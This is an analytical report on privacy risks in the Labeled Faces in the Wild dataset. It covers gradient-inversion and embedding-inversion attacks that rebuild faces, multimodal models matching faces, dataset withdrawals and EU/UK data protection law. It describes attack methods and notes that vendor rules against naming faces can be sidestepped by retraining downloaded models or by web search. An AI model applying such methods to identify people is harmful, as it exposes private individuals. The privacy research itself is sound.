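A gradient can sometimes reveal the picture itself. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start with random noise x′ and a random label y′ and compute the gradient ∇W′ that this made-up example would produce. They then adjust the noise and the label to bring that gradient closer to the real one, ∇W, by minimising

‖∇W′ − ∇W‖².

The picture starts as noise and changes while the model stays fixed, which is the reverse of normal training. If only one picture could have produced the real gradient, the noise gradually turns into that picture.

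They tested this attack on LFW and three other image datasets. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the average squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method, and the rebuilt pictures looked almost identical to the originals. Faces took more steps to rebuild than handwritten digits on a plain background, and larger batches took longer. Discarding more than about 20% of the gradient or adding strong noise stopped the attack, but on another dataset the noise cut the model's accuracy from 76% to about 45%.

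The networks in this experiment were unusual, however. The attack needs smooth mathematical functions, so the researchers replaced a standard component of the network and removed a feature that shrinks the image between layers. They also used untrained networks.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined whether such attacks work under realistic conditions. They tested modern networks for recognising and locating objects, assuming a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. They conclude that rebuilding pictures "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations", even when the update comes from a single picture. Their conclusion doesn't cover a server that tampers with the model, or an attacker who already has a good image generator for that type of picture. The second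 exception matters for faces because good face generators are easy to get.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) presents the risk as more serious, listing attacks that recover large batches, combine leaks from many training rounds or extract text from language models. But an attack that works in a favourable laboratory setting can still fail in an ordinary one. The 2019 result proves that gradients can reveal a face, but the later work gives good reason to doubt that they usually do.

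### Rebuilding faces from embeddings

Companies that run face recognition often store embeddings instead of photographs, partly to protect privacy. An attacker who steals an embedding may be able to turn it back into a face, even though it looks like an anonymous list of 512 numbers. The attacker submits many other photographs to the same recogniser, records the embedding of each, and trains a network to produce the photograph from the embedding. The network can then reconstruct the face from the stolen embedding.

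Researchers can measure success by testing whether a recogniser matches the rebuilt face to the original photograph or, in a harder test, to a different photograph of the same person. Passing the harder test is a better sign that the attack has recovered the person's features and not just the details of one picture. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) reports success rates on LFW of 95.2% on the easier test and 58.05% on the harder one, using a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand.

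In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) raised these scores to 99.9% and 95.1% by drawing the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth separately before completing the face. The two studies attacked different recognisers, so the improvement is not entirely due to the method. Against a second recogniser, the 2026 method scored 74.3% on the harder test. It scored only 33% on AgeDB, which has pictures of the same people at very different ages, so a face rebuilt from an old embedding would be a poor guide to how someone looks now.

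Recognisers with built-in privacy protection may not help much. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) attacked four of them with an image generator that can draw a given person. Other recognisers accepted the rebuilt faces in 68% to 84% of cases on average, about the same as for faces rebuilt from ordinary systems. Most of these privacy designs hide the input picture but leave the embedding unprotected. According to *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), even part of an embedding can be enough for an accurate reconstruction.

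Of the four attacks, rebuilding faces from embeddings has improved most clearly. If a project tried to protect the people in LFW by replacing their pictures with embeddings, others could still rebuild many of the faces and search for them.

### General AI models and LFW

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can compare faces without any special software. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel gave 27 freely downloadable models pairs of face pictures and asked whether both showed the same person. The table compares the best of these models on each test with two specialised recognisers. Guessing would score 50%.

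| Test | Best general model | Recogniser trained on synthetic faces | Recogniser trained on real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Cross-Pose LFW | 75.3% | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| Cross-Age LFW | 72.0% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Pairs 30 years apart | 68.5% | 90.4% | 98.3% |

The best general model on LFW, Qwen2-VL-7B, would have beaten every program known in 2010, but it made about 40 times as many mistakes as the better recogniser. Almost half of the models scored below 56%. Newer and larger models were not always better. For example, a later Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters scored only 79% on LFW.

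Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) had models rate the similarity of faces from 0 to 100. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. The best model, which its developers had tuned for faces, had an equal error rate of 5.1% on a test averaging about 20 images per person and 29.5% on another with fewer than four. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the number of images, since averaging many comparisons cancels out mistakes. If they are right, these models would do much worse on people with a single picture.

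*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on matching infrared and thermal images to ordinary photographs. A specialised system adapted to such images did best throughout. Most of the general models scored every pair, so they did not refuse to compare faces.

None of these studies included the leading commercial models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left them out because of the datasets' licence restrictions, and it is unclear how well the best models of late 2026 would do on LFW. Comparing two faces is also different from naming one, which requires a model to have learned the face together with the name or to be able to look the name up.

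OpenAI and Anthropic have said their models should decline to name people from their faces. Rules like these can stop casual users, but they do not cover a model someone has downloaded and can retrain. They may also be hard to apply to a model that can search the web, because it could use the background of a picture to find the original news page and read the name in the caption.

### Whether results on famous faces apply to private people

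Most of the evidence comes from people with many pictures online. Bernau and colleagues used the 100 most-pictured people in LFW, the people in the age test are all famous, and recognisers have often trained on the same celebrities used to test them. One could reasonably object that these systems recognise celebrities but would fail to recognise someone with few pictures online, such as a witness to a road accident.

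Specialised recognisers learn to compare faces in general, so their accuracy on LFW mostly doesn't depend on having seen the same people in training. When Wu and colleagues removed people who also appear in LFW from the training data, accuracy hardly changed. A recogniser trained on synthetic faces scored 98.3% on LFW without training on labelled pictures of real people, although the generator behind such faces has usually learned from real photographs.

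The objection is stronger for general models, which may answer "yes" because they recognise Tony Blair in both pictures. The infrared study partly checks this, since its pictures came from research recordings of a few hundred people, not the news. The models did worse than specialised systems there too, but the unfamiliar type of image could explain that. A better test would use ordinary photographs of volunteers who have never been in the news.

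LFW has only one picture each of 4,069 people, so these people appear only in mismatched pairs. LFW scores therefore don't measure how often a program would recognise any of them in another photograph.

Private people are also photographed differently. A security camera or a friend's phone may catch a face in shadow or from the side. Megvii's engineers found that near-perfect results on LFW did not carry over to identity photographs. Private people may therefore be harder to recognise, mainly because of how they are photographed rather than because they are unknown.

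The main protection for private people is that a searcher may find no other named picture of them. This protection was stronger in 2007, before most people had photographs of themselves on social media and employers' websites. One clear picture with a name can be enough to remove it.

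## Copies, licences and attempts to withdraw face datasets

LFW's creators could have deleted a person's picture from their server at her request, but they had little control over other people's copies. Gebru and colleagues record that anyone could download the whole dataset as a single file, free and without restrictions. The creators announced changes through an optional mailing list, so a request to delete a picture would not have reached many of the people who had it.

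### No licence and no permanent identifier

LFW had no licence, so its users never agreed to any terms, and those who uploaded it elsewhere broke no agreement with its creators. The creators did not own the copyright in the pictures, but they could still have set conditions for downloading the collection, such as a ban on redistributing it or a duty to delete pictures on request.

LFW also lacked a permanent identifier. Many scientific fields use DOIs, codes that lead to a record of a dataset even after the files have moved or disappeared. Later readers can check the record for a correction or withdrawal. Peng and colleagues looked for DOIs or similar identifiers for 38 datasets and found none. Only six of the 60 papers they sampled gave a web address or other directions for getting the data.

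TIB, a German science library, has given LFW three DOIs. *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dataset* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) names the dataset's creators. Another record, also under the name of Huang and colleagues, describes a block of 4,000 images. The latest, *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)* (2025), credits Lia, Zuob and Zhanga, who did not make LFW. The last letter of each surname looks like a footnote mark copied from a research paper. The DOIs came about 17 years after LFW's release, and people reading one record would not see a notice posted on another.

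### How the university download disappeared

Around spring 2025, the University of Massachusetts address for LFW stopped working. On 26 April, youcefouadjer (2025), a contributor to the machine learning library PyTorch, wrote that the dataset was "no longer available for download" and proposed that the software return an error when users tried to download it. PyTorch's developers accepted the change on 29 May. In *Unable to load the LFW dataset*, an undated report to a similar project, TensorFlow Datasets, antoninasereb wrote that the download had failed for about a month because the internet's naming system could no longer find the university's server.

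PyTorch's documentation page for *LFWPairs* now has instructions for downloading the files by hand and refers users to a "commonly used mirror" on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. An older scikit-learn file, *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dataset* (Grisel, 2011), listed the university's page as the official website. The description packaged with scikit-learn now refers readers to the same Kaggle page, and still describes the people in LFW as "famous people".

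None of these projects gives a reason for the disappearance, and neither the university nor LFW's creators seem to have explained it publicly. Somebody may well have switched off or renamed an old server. Creators who wanted to withdraw one dataset could have deleted its folder or posted a notice and left the rest of the server running, so it would be wrong to call this an ethical retraction.

People can still get LFW easily. In June 2026, Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, listed a full copy of the dataset by Huang and colleagues, at about 181 megabytes and with no terms of use. The loss of the university's page matters more than the loss of its download, because the page held the list of wrong names, the warnings about poorly represented groups and the 2019 disclaimer about commercial testing. Archived copies of the page exist, but a student who gets the pictures from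 a mirror has little reason to look for them.

### Two withdrawals in 2019

The best evidence on deliberate withdrawal comes from MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which their makers took offline in April 2019.

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proposed a test of recognising one million celebrities from pictures on the web. Their group at Microsoft released about 10 million scraped pictures of nearly 100,000 people and a list of one million names. In *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, Harvey (2021) found that the "celebrities" included academics, activists and critics of surveillance. A search of their Wikipedia descriptions for the word "journalist" returned 798 people with 69,219 pictures. One group with ties to the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime used the list of names to add about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people.

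DukeMTMC began as video that researchers at Duke University shot to test programs that follow people from one camera to the next. They set up eight cameras on campus and recorded 85 minutes from each on one day in March 2014, at a time when many students would be walking between classes. In *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* (2021), Harvey notes that the number of people is 2,700 in the original paper, 1,812 in the annotation file, and usually 2,000 in the researchers' later work.

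Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace traced the use of both datasets by reading the papers that used them. The users included companies that supplied face recognition to Chinese police, and researchers at Chinese military academies had used DukeMTMC. The *Financial Times* reported the findings in April 2019, and both datasets went offline that month.

Duke gave a fairly full explanation, though not on the dataset's website. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had approved filming only in a "defined indoor space" and access only on request. The researchers broke both conditions. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the same student newspaper.

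Microsoft said less, telling the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". In another statement, quoted in Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*, it said the site had been run by an employee who had since left. Peng and colleagues later found only filler text at MS Celeb's address, while Duke's address returned an error. A researcher who checked either page would not have learned that anyone had objected to the data.

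### Use after withdrawal

Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives and recorded how often papers published in 2020 used them. They also searched for surviving copies.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Copies of the original found | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
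| Online code collections still offering trained models | 20 | None found |

If the samples are representative, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M about 275 times and DukeMTMC about 370 times. Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* reports an earlier Princeton count of at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal.

The withdrawals may still have slowed the growth in use, and some of the work probably began before April 2019, since research takes time to publish. But slow publication doesn't explain all of the later use. Harvey describes a face recognition competition in October 2019 whose organisers supplied 25 gigabytes of cropped MS-Celeb-1M faces. The next month, researchers at Microsoft itself published a paper that used the dataset and released a smaller version of it.

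Peng and colleagues found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but the dataset stayed in use because many researchers preferred a derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers had cropped images of pedestrians from the video, using outlines that the Duke group had already drawn. In May 2026, Academic Torrents still listed this version as *Duke MTMC Dataset*, with 36,411 pictures and a blank licence field. In June 2026, the site still listed the Microsoft dataset by Guo and colleagues, which had appeared there within two months of its withdrawal.

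### Licences that disappeared with the datasets

Unlike LFW, MS-Celeb-1M had a licence, which limited use to non-commercial research and prohibited users from distributing the dataset or its derivatives. Microsoft published the licence on the dataset's website, so taking down the site removed the official copy of the licence while other people still had the images.

Developers had often ignored MS-Celeb-1M's restriction to non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 online code repositories containing models trained on the dataset. Only three passed on the restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could download one of these models and benefit from the dataset without ever handling its photographs.

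It is unclear whether releasing a trained model under a permissive licence breaks the dataset's original licence. Peng and colleagues found developers asking the same question online about ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of objects and people. A PyTorch representative replied that a trained model "may be considered derivative enough" for commercial use, but gave no official answer. Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use anecdotal, and a permissive licence does not prove that any company used a model. Dataset creators can reduce this uncertainty by stating whether their restrictions cover trained models.

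A ban on commercial use also does not cover many of the uses that people worry about most. DukeMTMC's terms had such a ban, but it would not clearly have excluded a military academy, which is not a business.

### What a person asking for removal would face

A woman with one picture in LFW who wanted it deleted would first have to discover that it was there. Even if the law gave her a right to erasure, she would then have to find everyone who held a copy. The 2018 datasheet lists a university email address for questions about the dataset, but the creators no longer offer a download at the university that they could remove her picture from.

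A woman who wanted her images removed from every public copy of the dataset would need to ask whoever maintains the Kaggle copy, scikit-learn's developers and the makers of any of the 20 or more derivatives that include her. If ten people or organisations held public copies, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to remove her, the chance that all ten would agree is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

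Torrents are harder to change. People who already have the file send pieces of it to others, whose software checks each piece against a fingerprint of the original. Removing one picture changes the fingerprint and so creates a new torrent, but the old one keeps working as long as somebody shares it. Nobody can search all the private computers that hold a copy. A Duke spokesman acknowledged to The Duke Chronicle that the university had "no way of knowing" how people who downloaded its dataset had used it.

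Deleting a photograph does not change a model already trained on it. The developer could retrain the model without the photograph, but the person pictured might have to prove that the developer had used it. The membership tests described earlier need at least two pictures and work poorly on models trained on very large datasets.

LFW adds little to this problem because researchers have mainly used it for testing. But almost half of the people in its test are also in MS1MV2, the version of MS-Celeb-1M that researchers use to train models, and removing them from LFW would not remove them from MS1MV2.

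Even partial removal could help the woman, since someone looking for her would probably try the most popular copies first. But removal works best before a dataset is released. The Duke researchers put up posters with a phone number and email address for anyone who wanted to be erased, and Tomasi reports that nobody got in touch. People may not have minded, may have missed the posters, or may not have realised that the video would be posted on a public website.

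### Explicit notices and the cost of deletion

When a dataset disappears without explanation, researchers can't tell whether to stop using it or look for another copy. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six datasets that their makers had fully or partly withdrawn. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels and pictures, publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. The makers of MegaFace wrote that their project had met its goals and that maintaining the data would be a burden. Their statement came soon after reports that the dataset might break an Illinois privacy law.

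Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report when they withdraw a dataset. The report would cover the risks, the timetable, how to appeal and who may still have access. A permanent identifier would lead to the report, and a central register would list withdrawn datasets. This would take little work for creators who already know why they are withdrawing their data.

A clear notice gives reviewers a reason to object when a withdrawn dataset is used, but it may not stop people from using it. Luccioni and colleagues found that Tiny Images was still in wide circulation, and researchers kept using CIFAR-10, a popular dataset made from it. Scientists also continue to cite retracted papers. It is unknown whether Tiny Images, which was withdrawn with a request to delete copies, fell out of use more than MS-Celeb-1M, which was withdrawn without a notice.

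LFW's creators could still publish such a notice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that government agencies, industry panels or public-interest groups publish one when a benchmark's developers have abandoned it. Because these groups may have their own motives, it says they should be especially open about their reasons. It also allows for an update that fixes faults and keeps the parts that work. For LFW, an update could replace the names with numbers, though this now gives only imperfect protection.

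Deleting every copy would prevent researchers from checking published results and critics from examining what a company had trained on. Wu and colleagues could count the people who appear in both LFW and MS1MV2 only because both datasets were still available five years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, the source of MS1MV2. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, two critics of scraped datasets, who want future researchers to be able to study such collections without repeating the harm. An archive open only to approved auditors would serve this purpose better than an anonymous torrent.

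### What conferences require in 2026

Conferences can influence researchers because publication matters to their careers. Three leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision have rules that discourage using withdrawn datasets.

Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. Authors should also check with the creators that a dataset is still available for use. For new datasets of real people, they should obtain explicit consent or explain why they could not.

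Under CVPR's 2026 guidelines, authors should not use DukeMTMC-ReID. The organisers "encourage (but do not require)" authors to check whether the people in existing datasets consented, and expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional cases. ECCV has the same rule on DukeMTMC-ReID for 2026, and asks authors who collect data about people how they will guarantee those people's right to be removed.

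Reviewers can undermine such rules by asking authors to compare their results with earlier work on a withdrawn dataset. *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, makes it a policy violation for reviewers to require such comparisons. If a popular dataset is still available but nobody knows whether an ethics board approved it, the page only encourages authors to discuss this.

None of these rules clearly covers LFW. Its creators have not publicly disowned it, so CVPR's ban on discredited datasets would not apply. Under the NeurIPS code, one could argue that they have discontinued it, since their download no longer works, but a broken server is weak evidence that they decided to discontinue it.

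NeurIPS has stricter rules for new datasets. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that authors must describe a dataset's limits, biases and intended uses in a standard machine-readable file. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines also require a licence, a description of any personal information and the address of any dataset from which the new one derives. If other conferences did the same, people could find derivatives without reading thousands of papers.

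These rules would have filled several gaps in LFW's documentation, but they would not have restored control over its copies. NeurIPS requires researchers whose papers it accepts to make their datasets publicly available, and generally recommends open licences. It allows stricter terms for sensitive data, and some of its preferred hosts can restrict access. Conference rules also don't directly bind students, or companies that don't publish.

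### Controlled access and who does the work

Peng and colleagues recommend that creators watch for misuse of a dataset after releasing it and update its terms. At a minimum, users would agree to conditions before downloading. For riskier data, creators would decide on each request for access and require permission for most new derivatives. They would also have a list of users to contact if somebody asked for removal.

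Reviewing applications might be manageable for research use. An estimated 2,900 papers had used LFW or a derivative by the end of 2020. If each had needed one application that took 20 minutes to review, the work would have taken the creators about 970 hours, or roughly two working weeks a year over 13 years. Approving every student who runs a scikit-learn example would take far longer, which is another reason to give students a smaller dataset.

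Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that other researchers already undervalue their work, and that being required to look after datasets long term might discourage them further. The worry is fair, especially for a small group whose grant has ended. Microsoft said that a former employee had run its site, which also shows how easily responsibility can depend on one person. A library or data archive could handle applications and keep the records, while the creators advised on difficult cases. Someone would still have to pay for this, and approved users could still leak copies.

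Introducing controlled access now would not recover the copies of LFW already in circulation. It would be easier to add a notice to the Kaggle page where PyTorch and scikit-learn both now send users. The notice could give the creators' warnings, the list of wrong names and a contact for removal requests, and it would reach many new users. Because LFW has no licence, its creators would have to ask whoever runs the page to add the notice.

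## Data protection law in the European Union and Britain

A woman who asks a laboratory in Paris or Leeds to delete her picture from its copy of LFW can base her request on data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. When Britain left the EU, it kept a very similar version with the same article numbers, the UK GDPR. Both laws give people rights over information about them, even if it is already public, and place duties on whoever holds it.

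No European or British court or regulator seems to have ruled on a laboratory's use of LFW, so anyone applying the law to the dataset has to reason from the text of the legislation and from cases about other collections.

### Whether the GDPR covers a download

A university laboratory in the EU that downloads LFW from Kaggle in December 2026 has duties under the GDPR as soon as the files are on its disk, because storing data counts as processing it. LFW is older than the GDPR, but the law still applies because the laboratory's own processing starts with the download. An organisation established in the EU must follow the GDPR whatever the nationality or residence of the people in the pictures, so an American in LFW has the same rights against the laboratory as a German.

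The university is the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data, and it can't pass its duties back to LFW's creators or to Kaggle. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes a similar attempt to shift responsibility. Someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a scraped dataset distributed as a list of links, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. A laboratory that stores LFW's pictures on its own disk could not give that answer.

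The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. A hobbyist who runs a face recognition tutorial at home is probably exempt, but a university that sets the same tutorial for a class is not.

### Names, numbers and the dead

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A picture with someone's name in the file name clearly qualifies.

Replacing the names with numbers would probably not change this. Under Recital 26, an explanatory note that precedes the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if somebody is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them. In 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to break the code. Copies of LFW with the names are still easy to get, so anyone could use them to break the code.

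The GDPR does not protect the dead, and the pictures in LFW are more than 20 years old. Crowd workers judged that about a fifth of them show people over 60, who would now be at least in their eighties. Of the seven political leaders with the most pictures, Colin Powell, Donald Rumsfeld, Ariel Sharon and Hugo Chávez have died. Their pictures make up 505 of the 1,288 in the scikit-learn lesson.

EU countries may make their own rules for dead people's data, and Denmark protects it for ten years after death. A laboratory in Copenhagen would still have duties concerning Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld, who died in 2021, while one in London would not. Laboratories do not know whether each of the 5,749 people in the dataset is still alive, except in a minority of cases, so in practice they have to treat the rest as living.

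### When a face becomes biometric data

The GDPR has stricter rules for some sensitive kinds of data, including biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51 a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication.

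Article 9 generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, but it covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. Whether it applies to a given picture can therefore change depending on what the laboratory does with it.

| What the laboratory does | Is the result biometric data? | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the pictures | No | Not on biometric grounds |
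| Computes an embedding of each face | Probably | Only if the purpose is unique identification |
| Searches the embeddings for a stranger's face | Yes | Yes |
| Labels each face by race | No | Yes, because the label reveals racial or ethnic origin |

LFW's own test is hard to classify. The laboratory could argue that it isn't trying to identify anyone, since it already knows the names and wants only an accuracy score. A regulator could answer that the program confirms or denies someone's identity 6,000 times, and that Recital 51 mentions authentication as well as identification. The regulator's reading seems safer to plan for, because an embedding that works well in the test works equally well in a search. But the laboratory's argument about its purpose is reasonable, and no court seems to have settled the question for a benchmark.

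The student's eigenfaces exercise fits the definition more clearly because it measures a face and outputs a name, even though its purpose is to learn statistics.

Article 9's prohibition applies to the laboratory even if its racial labels are unreliable. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the controller intended to obtain it.

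### Finding a lawful basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. If the data is sensitive, the laboratory also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9.

Consent cannot be the legal basis for using the images, because nobody asked the people in them for it. A public university would normally rely on its task of carrying out research in the public interest, and that task must have a foundation in national or EU law. A company would rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the interest be lawful, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the interests of the people concerned not outweigh it.

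Comparing recognition programs is a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the standard test works without names and a laboratory can often use data from people who agreed. When its interest is weighed against those of the people pictured, the laboratory can point out that it publishes only a score. But someone who was in the news once would hardly expect to be in a face recognition test two decades later, and Article 6 gives particular weight to the interests of children. A laboratory would have a reasonable case if it removed the names, kept the files off the web and computed only accuracy scores, but a poor one if it republished the named faces.

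EU countries must make exemptions from data protection rules for journalism where freedom of expression requires them. Such an exemption could cover Reuters when it publishes news pictures, but it depends on the purpose, so it doesn't automatically cover later uses of the same pictures. Countries must do the same for "academic expression", which could protect a historian who prints a news photograph in an article, but running a program over 6,000 pairs of pictures is hard to describe as academic expression.

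### Whether the people made their faces public

Article 9 has an exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject". This is narrower than the argument in LFW's datasheet that the pictures were already public, because the person must have made the data public. Photographers, agencies and Yahoo News published the pictures in LFW.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice read the exception strictly, applying it only when a person meant, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data available to the general public. Germany's competition authority had restricted how Facebook combined its users' accounts with data about their activity on other websites. One question was whether people make sensitive facts public when they visit a site such as a dating service or a political party's page and click buttons there. The court held that visiting the site does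 not make anything public, and that clicking a button does so only if the person has chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see the information.

A minister who calls a press conference probably passes this test, since the aim is to appear in the news. So does an actor who poses on a red carpet. A relative leaving a courthouse or a patient in a hospital does not pass, even if they saw the camera and didn't object, because tolerating a photographer is not a clear affirmative action. The laboratory would have to prove that the exception applied, but LFW has no record of the circumstances in which each picture was taken, so the laboratory could prove it for some famous people but not for the whole dataset.

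The ruling in *Schrems v Meta* (2024) limits the exception further. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had said at a public panel discussion in Vienna that he was gay. The judges accepted that he might have made this fact manifestly public, but held that the statement did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to personalise advertising.

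By analogy, a minister who shows their face to the cameras has not necessarily released a mathematical template of it. The analogy is imperfect, because Meta's data came from other sources, whereas a laboratory computes the template from the published picture, and the template arguably contains nothing the minister did not show. But a court that reads exceptions strictly might well treat the template as new data, because it can be used to search a million faces, which people looking at a newspaper can't do. Even if the exception did apply, the laboratory would still need a basis under Article 6 and could use no more data than necessary.

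The same doubt arose over MS-Celeb-1M in 2019. In a *Financial Times* report reprinted by BusinessDay, the technology policy researcher Michael Veale gave reasons to doubt that the people in that dataset had "expressly and clearly" made their faces public. He also thought the legal position had worsened as companies began to use the pictures for products as well as research.

### The research exceptions

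The exception for research is more promising. Article 9 allows the use of sensitive data when it is necessary for scientific research, which under Recital 159 is interpreted broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. But the exception must be based on an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned, so whether it applies can vary by country.

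German law permits such research without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people in the data. British law requires the research to be in the public interest and excludes research likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It also excludes research that leads to decisions about particular people, unless it is approved medical research. An ordinary LFW benchmark should easily avoid both exclusions. It is more doubtful that one more score on a nearly solved test is in the public interest, or that the researcher's interest in it substantially outweighs the interests of the people pictured.

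Article 89 requires researchers to use data that does not identify people if they can achieve their purpose that way. Otherwise they must use safeguards, such as pseudonyms where these are compatible with the research. A laboratory could pseudonymise LFW by replacing the names with numbers, and one that kept the names for no reason would struggle to claim the research exceptions.

### Notice, accuracy, objection and erasure

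An organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month. Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, especially in research. Recital 62 lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards as relevant. LFW is close to a typical case for the exception, because it has 5,749 people, no addresses and pictures from about 2003.

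The exception still requires the laboratory to protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. The laboratory could publish a page on its website stating that it holds LFW, explaining what it does with the pictures, and giving a contact. The page would take an hour to write, and a person could find it by searching for the dataset's name.

The duty of accuracy conflicts with the creators' request that users leave known naming errors uncorrected. Article 5 requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for their purpose. Because the duty depends on purpose, a laboratory could probably keep the original pairs for a benchmark and attach a list of corrections, but it could not defend using the wrong names in a gallery.

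A person pictured in LFW can object to the use of their data for reasons connected with their own situation, such as a violent former partner who is looking for them. A laboratory relying on legitimate interests must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. An objection to research use fails if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest, and national laws may further limit the right to object.

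If her objection succeeds, she can demand erasure. Article 17 lets researchers refuse if deletion is likely to make their research impossible or seriously impair it. That would be hard to claim for one person in LFW. The main test has 6,000 pairs, and a person with a single picture appears in about one of them on average. Deleting that pair would change a program's score by at most about 0.02 percentage points. The laboratory would also have to tell anyone it had given the picture to about the erasure, unless this proved impossible or took disproportionate effort. Removal is difficult in practice because these duties don't cover copies the laboratory doesn't know about.

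A laboratory that has replaced the names with numbers doesn't have to keep a list of names just to answer requests from people in the dataset. It must still act on a request if the person supplies enough information to be found, such as the picture itself.

### Three users compared

| | Face recognition developer | Fairness researcher | Student on a university course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable lawful basis | Legitimate interests | Public task or legitimate interests | The university's public task |
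| Sensitive data | Embeddings made to tell people apart | Race labels, and perhaps embeddings | Measurements used to name politicians |
| Most plausible exception | Research, under national law | Research, under national law | Manifestly made public |
| Weakest point | The line between research and product testing | Whether LFW is good enough to be necessary | Downloading everyone to use seven people |

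The developer has the most difficult position. A company that tests a new recognition method on LFW and publishes the results can describe this as research, but that is harder if it runs LFW to produce a figure for a sales brochure. Large-scale biometric processing also generally requires a written risk assessment beforehand. If the company trains a model on the pictures, some data protection duties may apply to the model too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case, according to how easily someone could extract the data.

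A fairness researcher has a better purpose but may handle more sensitive data, because racial labels come under Article 9 whatever the program does. The public interest in such research is strong, but the research exception covers only what is necessary, and LFW supports only weak conclusions about bias. A researcher who could use a balanced dataset of consenting volunteers would have trouble explaining why racial labels for the people in LFW were needed.

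The student poses the least risk. The lesson uses seven political leaders, who come closest to having made their faces public, and at least four of them are dead. The legal problem is the other 5,742 people in the download, because Article 5 makes data minimisation binding. A file with only the seven leaders would satisfy it. A regulator seems very unlikely to pursue a lecturer over this, but the breach is easier to prove than anything in the developer's case.

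### The ban on untargeted scraping

The EU's AI Act adds to the GDPR's rules on facial images. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Fines have been available since August 2025 and can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

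The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, the Commission defines a database as any collection organised so that a computer can search it quickly. The database can have other purposes, as long as it can be used to recognise faces. The Commission considers scraping untargeted if it takes in as much as possible without focusing on particular people or groups.

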